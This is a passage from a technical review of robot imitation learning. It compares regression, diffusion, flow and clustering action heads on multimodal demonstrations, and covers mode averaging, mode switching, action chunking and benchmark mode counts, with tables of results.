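The sampler must be much steeper when there are more modes. If 16 modes each receive at least 6% of the samples, L must be about 89 times the gap to keep in-between actions below 1%. A sampler that produces only one mode faces no such requirement, because N − 1 is then zero. Datres and colleagues therefore warn that techniques for keeping a network smooth, often used to stabilise training, can push it towards mode collapse.

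They tested the trade-off on their four navigation tasks. For each task, they kept the image fixed and drew 4,096 noise samples. They picked 100 pairs of samples that led to different valid routes and ran the policy at 101 evenly spaced points along the line between each pair. Steepness is the largest ratio of change in route to change in noise found where the output switched. The table gives steepness divided by the distance between the routes.

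| Task | Routes | Steepness, flow | Invalid samples, flow | Steepness, diffusion | Invalid samples, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0% | 7.7 | 0% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% | 20.6 | 0.1% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 59% | 2.1 | 58% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 53% | 3.5 | 55% |

The pattern fits the theory. On the 16-route tasks, the samplers were shallow and more than half of their output was invalid, yet they still reached an average of 95% to 99% of the routes across three training runs. A sampler can therefore reach every mode and still produce samples in the space between them.

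This pattern comes from only four tasks, though, and the two with 16 routes also leave less room for error around each route. The steepness figures are minimums. On Circle, the two noise points on either side of the switch were 0.155 apart, about the spacing of the test points, so the actual switch could be far sharper than measured.

### Removing stray samples

Pearce and colleagues saw the same kind of stray output on their claw machine, where a few diffusion samples fell outside every toy. People who generate images can discard a bad sample, but a robot normally carries out whatever action it samples. Pearce and colleagues proposed two remedies that need no retraining.

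One method is to run extra denoising steps at the lowest noise level. In the steering example, the prediction is steepest at that level, so extra steps push a stray command off the midpoint and towards a mode. The other method is to draw many actions (100 in the kitchen experiments), estimate how densely they are packed, and carry out the one in the densest region. If 4% of steering samples are spread over the crash range, the density there is about 0.04, compared with nearly 2 at the centre of each cluster, so a stray command would almost never be chosen.

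Both remedies removed the stray points on the claw machine and kept both modes, but reduced the variety within each. When the modes are uneven, choosing the densest sample also favors the more common one. With a 60/40 split, the more common mode would have the majority among 100 samples about 97% of the time, so the policy would almost never take the rarer route.

Guidance, the sharpening method that helped the discretised head on RoboCasa, hurt performance here. At its strongest setting, it cut the share of kitchen runs that completed four tasks from 63% to 8%. It also made the arm start with the bottom burner in 25% of runs, up from 7%, while people did so about 10% of the time.

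### Comparing heads on the same network

Most comparisons between heads also change the network, but Pearce and colleagues gave each head the same network, then repeated most of the comparison with a transformer. In the kitchen dataset's 566 demonstrations, people completed four of seven tasks in 25 different sequences. The table shows how often each policy completed at least four tasks, which people did 98% of the time.

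| Head | Simpler network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 50% | 69% |
| Independent bins | 18% | 34% |
| Clusters with an offset | 23% | 34% |
| Energy-based, random search | 0% | not tested |
| Diffusion | 68% | 77% |
| Diffusion with extra steps | 77% | 88% |
| Diffusion, densest of 100 samples | 79% | 89% |

Diffusion did best, but regression came second, well ahead of the two discretised heads that can represent several modes. Being able to represent several modes evidently does not guarantee a better policy. The network mattered about as much as the head, since regression with a transformer matched diffusion with the simpler network. With an even simpler network, diffusion scored only 45%.

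The result for clusters probably understates how well that method can perform. Pearce and colleagues could not reproduce the 44% that *Behavior Transformers* reported, and suggest that the larger network and longer history used in that paper may explain the difference.

They also compared the policies' task sequences with people's, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. With the simpler network, the distance was 1.91 for regression, 1.31 for plain diffusion and 1.06 for diffusion with extra steps. Choosing the densest sample raised the distance to 1.60 but also led to more completed tasks, as one would expect if this method favours common sequences over rare ones.

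In a second test, the policies trained on 45,000 actions from one skilled player, then played a shooting exercise in the video game Counter-Strike, scored in kills per minute. With a large pretrained image encoder, regression scored 17.8, plain diffusion 19.0 and diffusion with extra steps 24.0, while the human player scored 36.5. With a small encoder, the policies' scores were 6.9, 12.9 and 17.3, respectively. Upgrading the encoder helped the regression policy more than switching it to diffusion did. Each policy played only three ten-minute sessions, so the gap between 17.8 and 19.0 may be noise.

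### What Diffusion Policy achieved

Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 12 tasks, and the same average across 15 tasks in a later version of their paper. The improvement is relative, so a rise in success from 71% to 94% counts as a 32% improvement.

They tested convolutional and transformer denoising networks. These are some of the results from simulations in which the policies received object positions directly. Push-T scores measure how much of the target the block covered, and the others are success rates. The mixture head is the one with memory in Mandlekar and colleagues' study.

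| Task | Mixture | Implicit BC | Behavior Transformers | Diffusion, convolutional | Diffusion, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a tool | 31% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 87% |
| Pushing two blocks | 1% | 0% | 71% | 11% | 94% |
| Four kitchen tasks | 34% | 24% | 44% | 99% | 96% |
| Push-T | 61% | 84% | 70% | 91% | 79% |

The best diffusion policy led on every task, but on two of them the convolutional version did no better than an earlier method. Both versions use the same diffusion procedure, so the choice of network accounts for part of the difference. Implicit BC also did better than the mixture and Behavior Transformers on Push-T, where an action has only two numbers.

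On a real robot, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of Push-T trials, compared with 20% for the best version of the mixture and 0% for the best version of Implicit BC. Diffusion Policy also turned a mug to the required position in 90% of trials, poured sauce onto pizza dough in 79%, and spread the sauce in all of them. The mixture failed every trial of these three tasks.

These gaps are large, but the handling of modes may not explain all of them. On Push-T, the researchers left pauses in the demonstrations because the task required them, and they say the pauses contributed to the other two policies getting stuck. In simulation, they also gave each method the action format that suited it best, which was target positions for diffusion and velocities for the rest. The main comparisons don't include a plain regression policy with the same network. Researchers still dispute whether representing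 several modes is what makes generative heads perform well.

### Faster samplers and what they give up

In Pearce and colleagues' kitchen tests with the simpler network, regression took 1.5 milliseconds to produce an action, while diffusion with 50 steps took 63 milliseconds. The delay affects safety as well as convenience, because the robot acts on an old observation until the next action is ready.

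*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) lists consistency distillation among the methods that reduce this delay. This method trains a network to jump from a noisy action straight to the end of the path that a slower, already trained sampler would follow. Squared error causes much less trouble here than with demonstrations, because a deterministic slow sampler sends each starting noise to one fixed action, so the faster network isn't trained to match both left and right from the same input.

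The difficulty is concentrated at the boundary between modes. In the steering example, the perfect ten-step flow sampler has an overall slope of about 4,500 at zero noise, but no single step has a slope above 90. A one-step network has to produce the full slope in a single pass. If it learns a gentler slope, starting points near the boundary lead to commands between left and right. Datres and colleagues' bound applies to the complete map from noise to action, so reducing the number of steps does not relax it. They cite earlier work showing that one-step generators have to trade accuracy against smoothness when the modes are far apart.

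An ordinary flow network predicts a velocity directly, and its predictions need not be the slope of any single energy function. EnergyFlow, the recent method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, requires them to be. The policy still generates actions as a flow head does, but like Implicit BC it also has an explicit energy function, from which the researchers recover a reward for the task. They report better success rates at about the speed of an ordinary flow policy, without the slow search that Implicit BC needs to perform well.

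## Choosing one mode and keeping to it

Even if every command that a policy gives is valid, the vehicle can still hit the obstacle, because the policy chooses again whenever it receives a new observation. Suppose it picks left or right at random at five successive queries, with equal probability each time. All five choices agree in only

2 · (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

of runs, or 6.25%. In 62.5% of runs the choices split three to two, so the average command is 0.2 to one side and the vehicle drives almost straight at the obstacle. This is mode switching, and it can defeat any head that draws a fresh action at each query.

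### How the first movement breaks the tie

These figures assume that the vehicle's own movement doesn't affect the next choice, but normally it does. Once the vehicle has moved a little to the left, its camera shows a view that appears in the demonstrations mostly when drivers were passing on the left, so a policy that reproduces the demonstrated proportions will probably choose left again.

How fast this happens depends on how far the vehicle moves between queries. Suppose drivers approach the obstacle with a sideways spread of σ = 10 centimetres, and a vehicle moves d centimetres towards its chosen side after each query. If a vehicle that started in the centre has gone left k times, the share of demonstrators at its position who were also going left is

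1 / (1 + exp(−2k²d²/σ²))

Multiplying these shares for k = 1 to 4 gives the probability that all five choices agree:

| Sideways movement per query | Runs that keep to one side |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 6% |
| 2 cm | 16% |
| 5 cm | 54% |
| 10 cm | 88% |

At 5 centimetres per query, most of the switches come at the second query, when the vehicle probably still has room to change sides.

The tie lasts longer if the robot moves slowly or keeps returning to where both choices look reasonable. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in simulation. On Push-T, a robot jittered until time ran out, alternating between pushing the block to the right and going round to push it upwards. In a kitchen task, an arm had almost reached the light switch when it changed course for a knob and collided.

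### Why acting without feedback can help

One remedy is a longer execution horizon, so that the robot moves farther between queries to the policy and has fewer opportunities to switch modes. Roboticists have often found that success rises with the execution horizon up to a point and then falls, because a robot cannot correct its errors while it carries out a long chunk.

Zeng and colleagues argue that long execution horizons mainly make up for short memory. Most policies receive only the latest one or two observations, while a human demonstrator remembers what they were doing. If the same view appears at several stages of a demonstration, the policy can't distinguish those stages. With an execution horizon of T actions, it has only about a 1 in T chance of having to choose at any given ambiguous moment. It also can't get trapped in a loop shorter than T actions, because each chunk carries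 it past the point where the loop would restart.

They tested this by changing the demonstrator. Each policy received two observations and predicted 15 actions, and they tried execution horizons from 1 to 15 on four simulated tasks. An intermediate horizon worked best on every task with human demonstrations, but the best horizon was 1 when the demonstrations came from a program that chose its actions using only information the policy could also observe.

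A program differs from a person in many ways, so the most informative test compares two programs. On a task of screwing a leg into a table, Zeng and colleagues added hidden behaviors to the program, such as waiting an undisclosed number of steps and repeating its alignment movements an undisclosed number of times. An intermediate horizon again performed best. The robots that failed with short horizons often hovered over the table leg, repeating a valid approach without picking the leg up.

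Zhao and colleagues offered another explanation, that longer chunks leave fewer decisions in which errors can build up. Zeng and colleagues found some support for it. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the simple program did best with a horizon of 4. With 200 or more, that advantage disappeared. Adding corrections at the points where policies had failed barely changed the best horizon. Zeng and colleagues ran these comparisons only on the table-leg task, though, and acknowledge an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues in which long horizons helped even without hidden information.

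If missing history is the main problem, giving the policy more of it should make frequent queries work better. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. The robot took ten actions a second, and each figure comes from 20 trials:

| Task | Observations in the input | Query every 2 actions | Every 4 | Every 8 |
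|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The longest horizon did best on both tasks with two observations, and the shortest did best with eight. That reversal is more convincing than the differences between the best scores (90% against 75%, and 85% against 80%), which 20 trials are too few to establish. Twelve observations did worse than eight when the robot queried the policy often, probably because longer inputs need more training data. Longer histories also lowered success substantially in one of the two Push-T simulators.

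In the steering example, a long memory doesn't help with the first choice, because the approach looks the same for both sides. Once the policy has picked a side, its memory includes that choice. No demonstrator weaves from side to side, so a policy that had learned the data perfectly wouldn't either. Zeng and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that having several modes should not by itself cause repeated switching, although learning errors might.

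### When frequent queries help

Acting without feedback does more harm when the environment is less predictable. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a row of 11 positions. The demonstrator moved forward one position at a time but paused for five steps in the middle, and the policy had to reproduce the pause. When every move worked, an execution horizon of 10 reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour exactly and a horizon of 1 did worst. When moves failed at random, a horizon of 5 came closest to the demonstrator at a 20% failure rate, and a horizon of 1 came closest at 40%.

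Regression policies can benefit from frequent queries for a different reason. Yang reports that a policy trained by regression with squared error never succeeded on the avoiding task when it received a new observation every ten steps, but always succeeded when it received one every two steps. The likely explanation is that the arm's drift to one side indicated which route to follow, and that this information arrived too late when observations were ten steps apart.

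Yang did not plan this comparison in advance. A planned test on the same task examined whether frequent queries reduced the advantage of sampling heads over absolute-error regression, but it was inconclusive (95% interval for the reduction, −0.04 to 0.97). On a camera-based sorting task, querying every two steps instead of ten raised the success rate of squared-error regression by 24 percentage points (interval, 9 to 40). The result of comparing two heads may therefore depend as much on the execution horizon as on the heads.

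### Averaging overlapping chunks

ACT, the policy by Zhao and colleagues, can query at every step and still move smoothly. Each new chunk overlaps with earlier ones, so the robot has several predictions for the same moment, and it carries out a weighted average of them. This is temporal ensembling. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the command at each moment is

λ · (new prediction) + (1 − λ) · (previous prediction)

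with λ = 0.5 by default. If the old chunk goes left and the new one goes right, the average is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0, which hits the obstacle. The head has represented both modes correctly, and the averaging step has recreated the failure that the head was meant to prevent.

Averaging more chunks makes this worse if the policy picks each chunk's side independently. With five equally weighted chunks, the average falls in the crash range 62.5% of the time, and with 100 it almost always does. ACT is less prone to this problem because it gives the same chunk whenever it receives the same observation. Its successive chunks disagree only if its output changes sides as the robot moves. A diffusion or flow head draws a new random sample at each query, so only the robot's movement and the policy's memory can keep successive samples on the same side.

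When Liu and colleagues applied temporal ensembling to diffusion policies on seven simulated tasks, success rose on several and fell on two. The best value of λ also varied considerably between tasks. They suspect that averaging helps when successive chunks follow the same strategy and hurts when they don't.

### Picking the sample that fits the previous plan

Bidirectional decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, selects one whole chunk instead of averaging several. At every step, the policy draws a batch of candidate chunks, 16 by default, and scores each one in two ways. The first score measures how far the candidate lies from the plan chosen at the previous step:

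L_B = Σ_τ ρ^τ · |new action at t + τ − previously planned action at t + τ|

Here ρ is 0.5, so a disagreement about the next action counts twice as much as one about the action after it. The second score is lower for candidates that lie close to samples from the fully trained policy and far from samples from an early, poorly trained version of it. The robot carries out the first action of the candidate with the lowest total score.

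If half the samples go each way, the chance that none of the 16 matches the current side is 1 in 65,536. If the robot is on a route that only 10% of samples follow, the chance is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, at each query. That 10% will usually rise as the robot moves along the route, but until it does, the robot is likely to leave a rare mode sooner than a common one. The method also needs a head that produces varied samples, so it can't help a regression policy.

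On the seven tasks, bidirectional decoding improved the success of diffusion policies by a relative 32% over drawing one new chunk at every step. Adding temporal ensembling raised the gain to 46%, as expected if averaging is harmless once the chunks agree on a mode. When a real robot had to pick up a moving cup, bidirectional decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives.

The baseline of one new chunk at every step is a weak one, because engineers commonly let the robot carry out several actions per query. Liu and colleagues' tests of VQ-BeT on Push-T include that option. They disturbed the robot's movements with increasing amounts of random noise:

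| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions per query | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Several actions per query, bidirectional decoding | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| New query at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| New query at every step, temporal ensembling | 52.6% | 35.7% | 18.4% |
| New query at every step, bidirectional decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

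Without noise, acting on longer chunks still scored about ten points higher than bidirectional decoding applied at every step, so the method recovers only part of the performance lost by querying frequently. With strong noise, querying frequently worked much better, but temporal ensembling lost most of that advantage. Drawing and comparing 16 samples took 25.9 milliseconds instead of 13.2.

### Joining a new chunk to one already under way

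Large models add another difficulty, because the robot must do something while it waits for the next chunk. According to *DiscreteRTC* (2026), even a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA took 321 milliseconds to produce an action on a server graphics card, while robots typically need a command every 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the robot switches to a new chunk as soon as it arrives, and that chunk belongs to another mode, the robot jerks from one plan to the other.

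*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) treats this as inpainting, the image-editing task of filling in a missing region so that it fits the rest of the picture. The old chunk already determines what the robot will do while the model computes a new one. The paper's method, real-time chunking, generates a new chunk that is compatible with those actions.

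Take a chunk of H = 50 actions at 50 actions a second, with a computing delay of 100 milliseconds, or d = 5 actions. If the robot starts computing a new chunk every s = 25 actions, the new chunk has three parts, which *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes:

1. The first 5 actions will already have passed when the new chunk is ready, so the method steers them fully towards the old plan.
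2. The next 20 also appear in the old plan. The method steers them towards it with steadily decreasing strength.
3. The last 25 lie beyond the end of the old plan, and the policy is free to choose them.

The flow head does the steering by correcting the partly formed chunk at every denoising step. If the vehicle has started to pass on the left, the new chunk must begin by going left, and a head that produces consistent chunks will then continue on that side. The method requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d, so here the robot could start a new chunk after 5 to 45 actions.

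The corrections take time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that this added delay may lower performance, and proposes adapting the policy during training instead. Zeng and colleagues object more broadly to all methods that tie new actions to old ones. These methods allow more frequent queries, but each query can change the plan less, so the engineer has replaced the execution horizon with another setting that controls the same trade-off. If a pedestrian steps into the left-hand route, a strong pull towards the old plan makes it harder to change route.

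### Randomness only where the routes divide

A policy has no need to choose at random when the demonstrations all do the same thing. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, change the starting point of a flow head so that it is random only where the demonstrations differ:

starting point = (1 − w) · recent actions + w · Gaussian noise

A small network uses the current observation to predict a separate value of the weight w for each action dimension. When w is close to 1, the head behaves like an ordinary flow policy and can choose either side. When w is close to 0, it starts from the robot's recent actions.

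Suppose the vehicle has been steering left at −1 and w has fallen to 0.2. The starting point is then −0.8 plus 0.2 times the noise, which is positive only about 3 times in 100,000. If negative starting points lead left, the vehicle will almost certainly continue left, even though the policy has no explicit record of its choice.

Training alone would push w towards 0 everywhere, because recent actions usually predict the next ones well. Jia and colleagues add a loss that prevents this. For each moment in the dataset, they find others with similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. The loss is positive whenever the starting points vary less than those next actions do.

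That measure detects spread, which can occur without several modes. The average difference between two commands is 1 both when commands are split evenly between −1 and +1 and when they are spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The measure also matches moments by their recent actions, not their images, so two different scenes can look like a disagreement. Either error would add unnecessary randomness, which reduces efficiency but should not bring back averaging. A weight that is too low where several modes do exist is more dangerous, because every run would then start from nearly the same point, as in regression.

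Jia and colleagues report that in tests on four real tasks, MARS raised average success by 16.67% and cut computing delay by 83.20% compared with ordinary flow matching. Much of the time saved comes from using fewer denoising steps when w is low. MARS still draws a new sample at each query near a fork, so it reduces switching more after the routes have separated than while they overlap.

### Deciding once with ElevateHead

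Yang's *ElevateHead* makes the choice explicit and then stores it. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, it groups the demonstrations by the path of the robot's hand relative to its starting point. It allows up to 32 groups, and each group counts as a mode. Nobody has to label the routes.
2. It marks a training observation as a decision point if the next ten actions there have at least two modes, using Yang's own version of the estimator that Mazza, Datres and colleagues used in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. A small network learns to recognise decision points and to predict the probability of each mode.
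3. When the robot reaches its first decision point, a gate checks whether the choice is really open. If one mode is nearly certain, the policy continues without choosing a mode.
4. If the choice is open, the policy draws one mode and gives it to the action network as an extra input until the end of the run.

The action network predicts a cluster and an offset, as in *Behavior Transformers*. Training omits the mode input a quarter of the time so that the network can also act without it.

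The gate was hard to design. Yang's second to fourth versions divided the entropy of the mode probabilities by its maximum, log M for M modes, and committed if the result was at least 0.5. If there were two equally likely routes but the grouping produced 30 modes, with the probability split evenly between two of them, the result was log 2 / log 30, or 0.20, so the gate did not commit. The fifth version lowers the threshold to log 2 / log M when M is greater than 4, so it commits if the entropy is at least that of two equally likely modes.

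Yang tested the fifth version on Kitchen, a task not used in designing it. It completed all four sub-goals in 45.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for *Behavior Transformers*. The 95% interval for the gain is 12.9 to 18.8 percentage points. The fourth version, which uses the same trained networks, succeeded in 24.8% of runs when Yang kept the gate shut. That comparison isolates the effect of the stored choice better than the one with *Behavior Transformers* and suggests that committing to a mode added about 20 percentage points.

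How long the policy keeps its choice affects its performance. The fourth version chose again whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, and it scored 6.3 points below *Behavior Transformers* on Kitchen. The arm often moves little while it handles an object, so the rule triggered about four times per run. A variant of the fifth version that chose again after each completed sub-goal scored 42.7%, close to the 45.2% from a single choice.

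The method is much less successful when objects start in different places. On an aligning task, the fifth version's network assigned nearly all the probability to one mode at decision points, although the scene hardly predicted which mode demonstrators would use. The policy committed in only 3% of runs. An exploratory variant committed in 59%, with no detectable change in success. The fourth version did not beat *Behavior Transformers* at stacking, and each of the first four versions did worse than it on at least one new task. On the simple obstacle task, the fourth version almost never committed when the demonstrations were reduced from 400 to 100.

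These results all come from simulation, in a single-author preprint. The preprint discloses that Yang had registered the fourth version as the last but then built the fifth. Some of Yang's baselines are also weak. *Behavior Transformers* reported 44% on Kitchen with its own training setup, about the same as ElevateHead's score.

Committing to a route becomes a problem when that route is no longer usable. Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that had not appeared in training, and all the sampling heads, including ElevateHead, succeeded in only 33% to 48% of runs. Many of those successes may be luck, since a policy that picks evenly between a clear route and a blocked one succeeds half the time without ever recovering. As Yang concludes, recovery requires a new decision, which a stored choice prevents. A safety filter that keeps the robot to its planned path has the same problem.

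### Choices from outside the policy

A supervisor can choose the mode for the policy, as with the driving commands that Codevilla and colleagues added for junctions. Each command stays the same throughout the turn, which also prevents switching between modes. ElevateHead also lets a supervisor set the mode. On Kitchen, when Yang set the mode by hand, the first completed sub-goal was the main one for that mode in 95.4% of successful runs. Success ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the mode, so a supervisor who knows which modes work well could do much better than a random draw.

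A command settles only the choices it names. "Turn right" doesn't specify which side of a parked van to pass, and if nobody labelled that choice in the demonstrations, the policy must still make it. The policy also needs some way to reject a command it can't follow, such as a right turn into a closed road.

Engineers can instead choose the mode while they collect the data. Gandhi and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure how compatible a new demonstration is with an existing policy, and used it to filter demonstrations and guide people towards compatible ones. In the steering example, if the first drivers all passed on the left, the method would guide later drivers to the left too, and even a regression head could then learn the task. However, the policy would then have no alternative if something blocked the left, which is also the drawback of deleting one of the arm's two postures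 from the data. Engineers also have to distinguish a conflicting demonstration from a useful one that shows how to recover from an unusual position.

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, tested driving with and without an outside choice in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their policies received a map-like view from above. In one experiment the view showed the planned route, and in the other it did not, so the policy had to choose for itself at each junction. Diffusion-2BC is a diffusion policy with an additional regression head during training. Both heads share one image encoder, and the combined loss is

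α · (regression error) + (1 − α) · (denoising error)

The researchers use the regression head to help the encoder learn useful features. They discard the head after training, so its averaged actions never reach the car.

With the route visible, both diffusion policies completed every run at their best saved versions, while regression completed an average of 83% of the allowed time before an infraction ended the run. Its remaining failures can't come from not knowing which way to turn. Without the route, the policies trained on 34 routes, and the researchers measured how far each one drove from a fixed starting point, in the simulator's own units:

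| Policy | Training town, average | New town, average |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 125 | 71 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion-2BC | 305 | 384 |

In the training town, plain diffusion did worse than regression. Its routes varied from run to run, but Machado and Antonelo found that the variation often didn't correspond to different decisions at junctions. One saved version drove 4.5 units in one run and 365 in another. Regression repeated exactly the same path each time. Diffusion-2BC drove farthest and sometimes took different routes, although the saved versions that most clearly varied their routes were not the ones that drove farthest.

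These distances are a poor measure of safe driving, because the researchers turned off the checks for red lights and stop signs and relaxed the one for driving in the wrong lane. They also tested a saved version of each policy every ten training epochs and reported the best average over five runs, which favours policies whose results vary a lot. The experiment shows that a better encoder can help a policy drive farther without a planned route, but it does not measure how often the policy switched from one direction to another at a junction.

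## Whether multimodality explains the success of generative heads

Roboticists often explain the good results of diffusion, flow and other generative heads with an argument in five steps:

1. Demonstrations contain several modes for the same observation.
2. A regression head averages them.
3. The average action fails.
4. A generative head keeps the modes apart.
5. Generative heads therefore perform better than regression heads.

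Tests with known modes have shown that regression policies can average them. These tests don't show how often ordinary robot datasets contain modes that regression would average, or whether such modes account for the gaps in benchmark scores between regression and generative heads. Averaging could be rare in ordinary datasets. It could also be fairly common and still explain little of the gap, if generative heads have some other advantage.

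### The case for the usual explanation

Good experiments support the argument. The clustered policy in *Behavior Transformers* learned to push two blocks in either order, which regression policies never did. In Pearce and colleagues' kitchen tests, diffusion outperformed regression even when both used the same network.

The argument can also hold when few observations are ambiguous. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions in a run and the demonstrators disagree at only one of them, where the average action knocks something over. A policy that averages there will fail every run, although 99% of its training data is unimodal. Anyone who measures the mean number of modes across the whole dataset will get a value close to 1 and could easily miss the problem.

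Small benchmarks may also understate the problem of mode averaging, because a network trained on few demonstrations can switch between modes instead of averaging them. Switching is harder with larger datasets, and demonstrations from more operators include more ways of doing the same task. On this view, benchmarks with a few hundred demonstrations from one skilled person are poorly suited to showing whether multimodality matters.

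### A robot task with two safe grasps

The clearest physical example is the surgical grasping task that Datres and colleagues built. Their policies received only four numbers, the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open, so nothing in the observation indicated which side of the delicate region to choose. Each policy had 20 trials:

| Policy | Sides used | Trials that grasped the delicate region | Successes |
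|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | neither | 20 | 0 |
| Flow | both | 1 | 19 |
| CVAE | both | 2 | 17 |
| CVAE, MMD matching | both | 3 | 13 |
| CVAE, Sinkhorn matching | one | 2 | 17 |
| Latent variable drawn by a flow | both | 0 | 16 |

MMD and Sinkhorn are two ways of comparing the overall distribution of latent values with the prior.

Regression failed, as the usual argument predicts. But the policy that always went to the same side succeeded as often as the CVAE that used both sides, and more often than two other policies that used both. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish 17 successes from 19. This task therefore required less than the fourth step of the argument implies. The robot had to pick a valid side, and it made little difference whether the policy could also have picked the other one.

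The result is strong evidence that averaging collapse can happen on a real robot and do harm, but it doesn't show how common the collapse is, because the researchers designed this task to be ambiguous.

### Counting modes in benchmark datasets

To find out how common multimodality is, Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in several popular datasets. They sampled 1,000 moments from each one and processed each moment in four steps:

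1. Find the most similar state in every other demonstration of the same task, and keep those within a fixed distance.
2. Take the action chunk that followed each of these states and compress it to two numbers, using the two directions in which the chunks vary most.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and compressed chunks together, then use it to predict the distribution of chunks at the exact state in question.
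4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution, move each one uphill to the nearest peak, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

Actions change gradually as the robot moves, so without the third step, a smooth change across neighbouring states could look like disagreement between demonstrators.

On the four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On the standard simulated benchmarks they were barely above 1. The table compares the estimates for chunks of 10 actions with policies' scores at the end of training. LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated manipulation tasks in which the policy receives a written instruction. The last column gives the score of the best of five latent-variable policies on each dataset, which somewhat overstates how well such policies perform.

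| Dataset | Average modes | Regression | Flow | Best latent-variable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, final overlap from 0 to 1 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen, goals out of 4 | 1.14 | 2.76 | 2.53 | 3.21 |
| BlockPush, goals out of 2 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| LIBERO, success | 1.01 | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| Meta-World, success | 1.04 | 58% | 34% | 74% |

Regression is competitive on most of these tasks. It scored almost perfectly on BlockPush, where the demonstrators push two blocks in either order, so its earlier failure on a similar task in *Behavior Transformers* was probably due more to the network than to the regression loss. The generative policies differ from one another at least as much as they differ from regression. On Meta-World, flow did much worse than regression and one CVAE did much better. Meta-World has an average of 1.04 modes, so neither result looks like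 a consequence of averaging across modes. Training problems clearly contributed to the differences, because the flow policy's BlockPush score fell from 1.61 at its best checkpoint to 0.47 by the end of training.

### What the counts could miss

A task can average close to one mode and still contain a single dangerous fork. If every moment has either one mode or two, Push-T's average of 1.07 means that about 7% of moments have two. A run with 100 decisions would then contain about seven ambiguous ones. Even LIBERO's average of 1.01 allows one or two. Datres and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be concentrated at starting points and branching points. The counts do contradict the idea that demonstrators disagree throughout these tasks.

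The estimator can also miss modes. Compressing a chunk to two numbers hides any disagreement in other directions. The 2.5% cut-off drops rare choices, although these would hardly move the average anyway. Sparse data is a bigger worry. Under a stricter definition of "similar", the estimate for Kitchen became exactly 1.000 at both chunk lengths, with zero entropy. One would expect this result if hardly any moments had enough neighbours to reveal a second mode.

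The Push-T result is also odd, because lengthening the chunk from 10 actions to 30 lowered the estimate from 1.068 to 1.005. Adding actions to a chunk can't close a gap between two groups that already differ in their earlier actions, so the true count at a given moment can't fall. The drop must come from the estimation or from a change in the sample, since moments near the end of a demonstration drop out when fewer than 30 actions remain.

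Some of these errors would raise the estimates rather than lower them. If the recorded state leaves out where the objects are, two different scenes look identical and their different actions count as two modes. This makes the low estimates more convincing.

Sparse data affects the policy as well as the estimator. If no two demonstrations are similar enough to reveal a conflict, the network has no conflicting actions to average. The counts may therefore be a fair guide to how a policy trained on these datasets behaves, even if they underestimate how much people would disagree in exactly the same situation.

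### Giving regression the same network

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual explanation most directly in *Much Ado About Noising*. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given generative heads better networks. To test this, they trained three networks designed for diffusion policies, each as both a flow policy and a regression policy. The regression version kept the whole network but always received zeros where the flow version received noise and a time. Most of the networks had about 20 million parameters, and the flow policies used nine refinement steps.

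The comparison covered 28 benchmarks with object positions, camera images, 3D point clouds or written instructions as input. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of them. Some of the results are shown below, for the best network and checkpoint of each head, averaged over three training runs. The Push-T figures are scores and the others are success rates.

| Task | Input | Flow | Regression |
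|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | positions | 98% | 95% |
| Push-T | images | 92% | 90% |
| Four kitchen tasks | positions | 100% | 98% |
| Fitting a square nut, mixed operators | positions | 90% | 94% |
| Moving a hammer, skilled operators | positions | 88% | 68% |
| Moving a hammer, mixed operators | positions | 52% | 28% |
| Moving a hammer, skilled operators | images | 84% | 94% |
| Hanging a tool | positions | 86% | 68% |
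| Hanging a tool | images | 78% | 44% |

The heads perform almost equally on Push-T and Kitchen, two of the tasks that researchers most often cite as multimodal. The large gaps appear on hanging a tool and moving a hammer, and Pan and colleagues attribute them to the precision these tasks demand. Data from mixed operators, which should contain more modes than data from skilled ones, didn't consistently favour flow. Regression was slightly ahead on the nut task, and the gap on the hammer task was 24 points with mixed operators and 20 with skilled ones.

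The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of head. On the tool-hanging task with object positions as input, success rates across the three networks ranged from 40% to 68% for regression and from 68% to 86% for flow.

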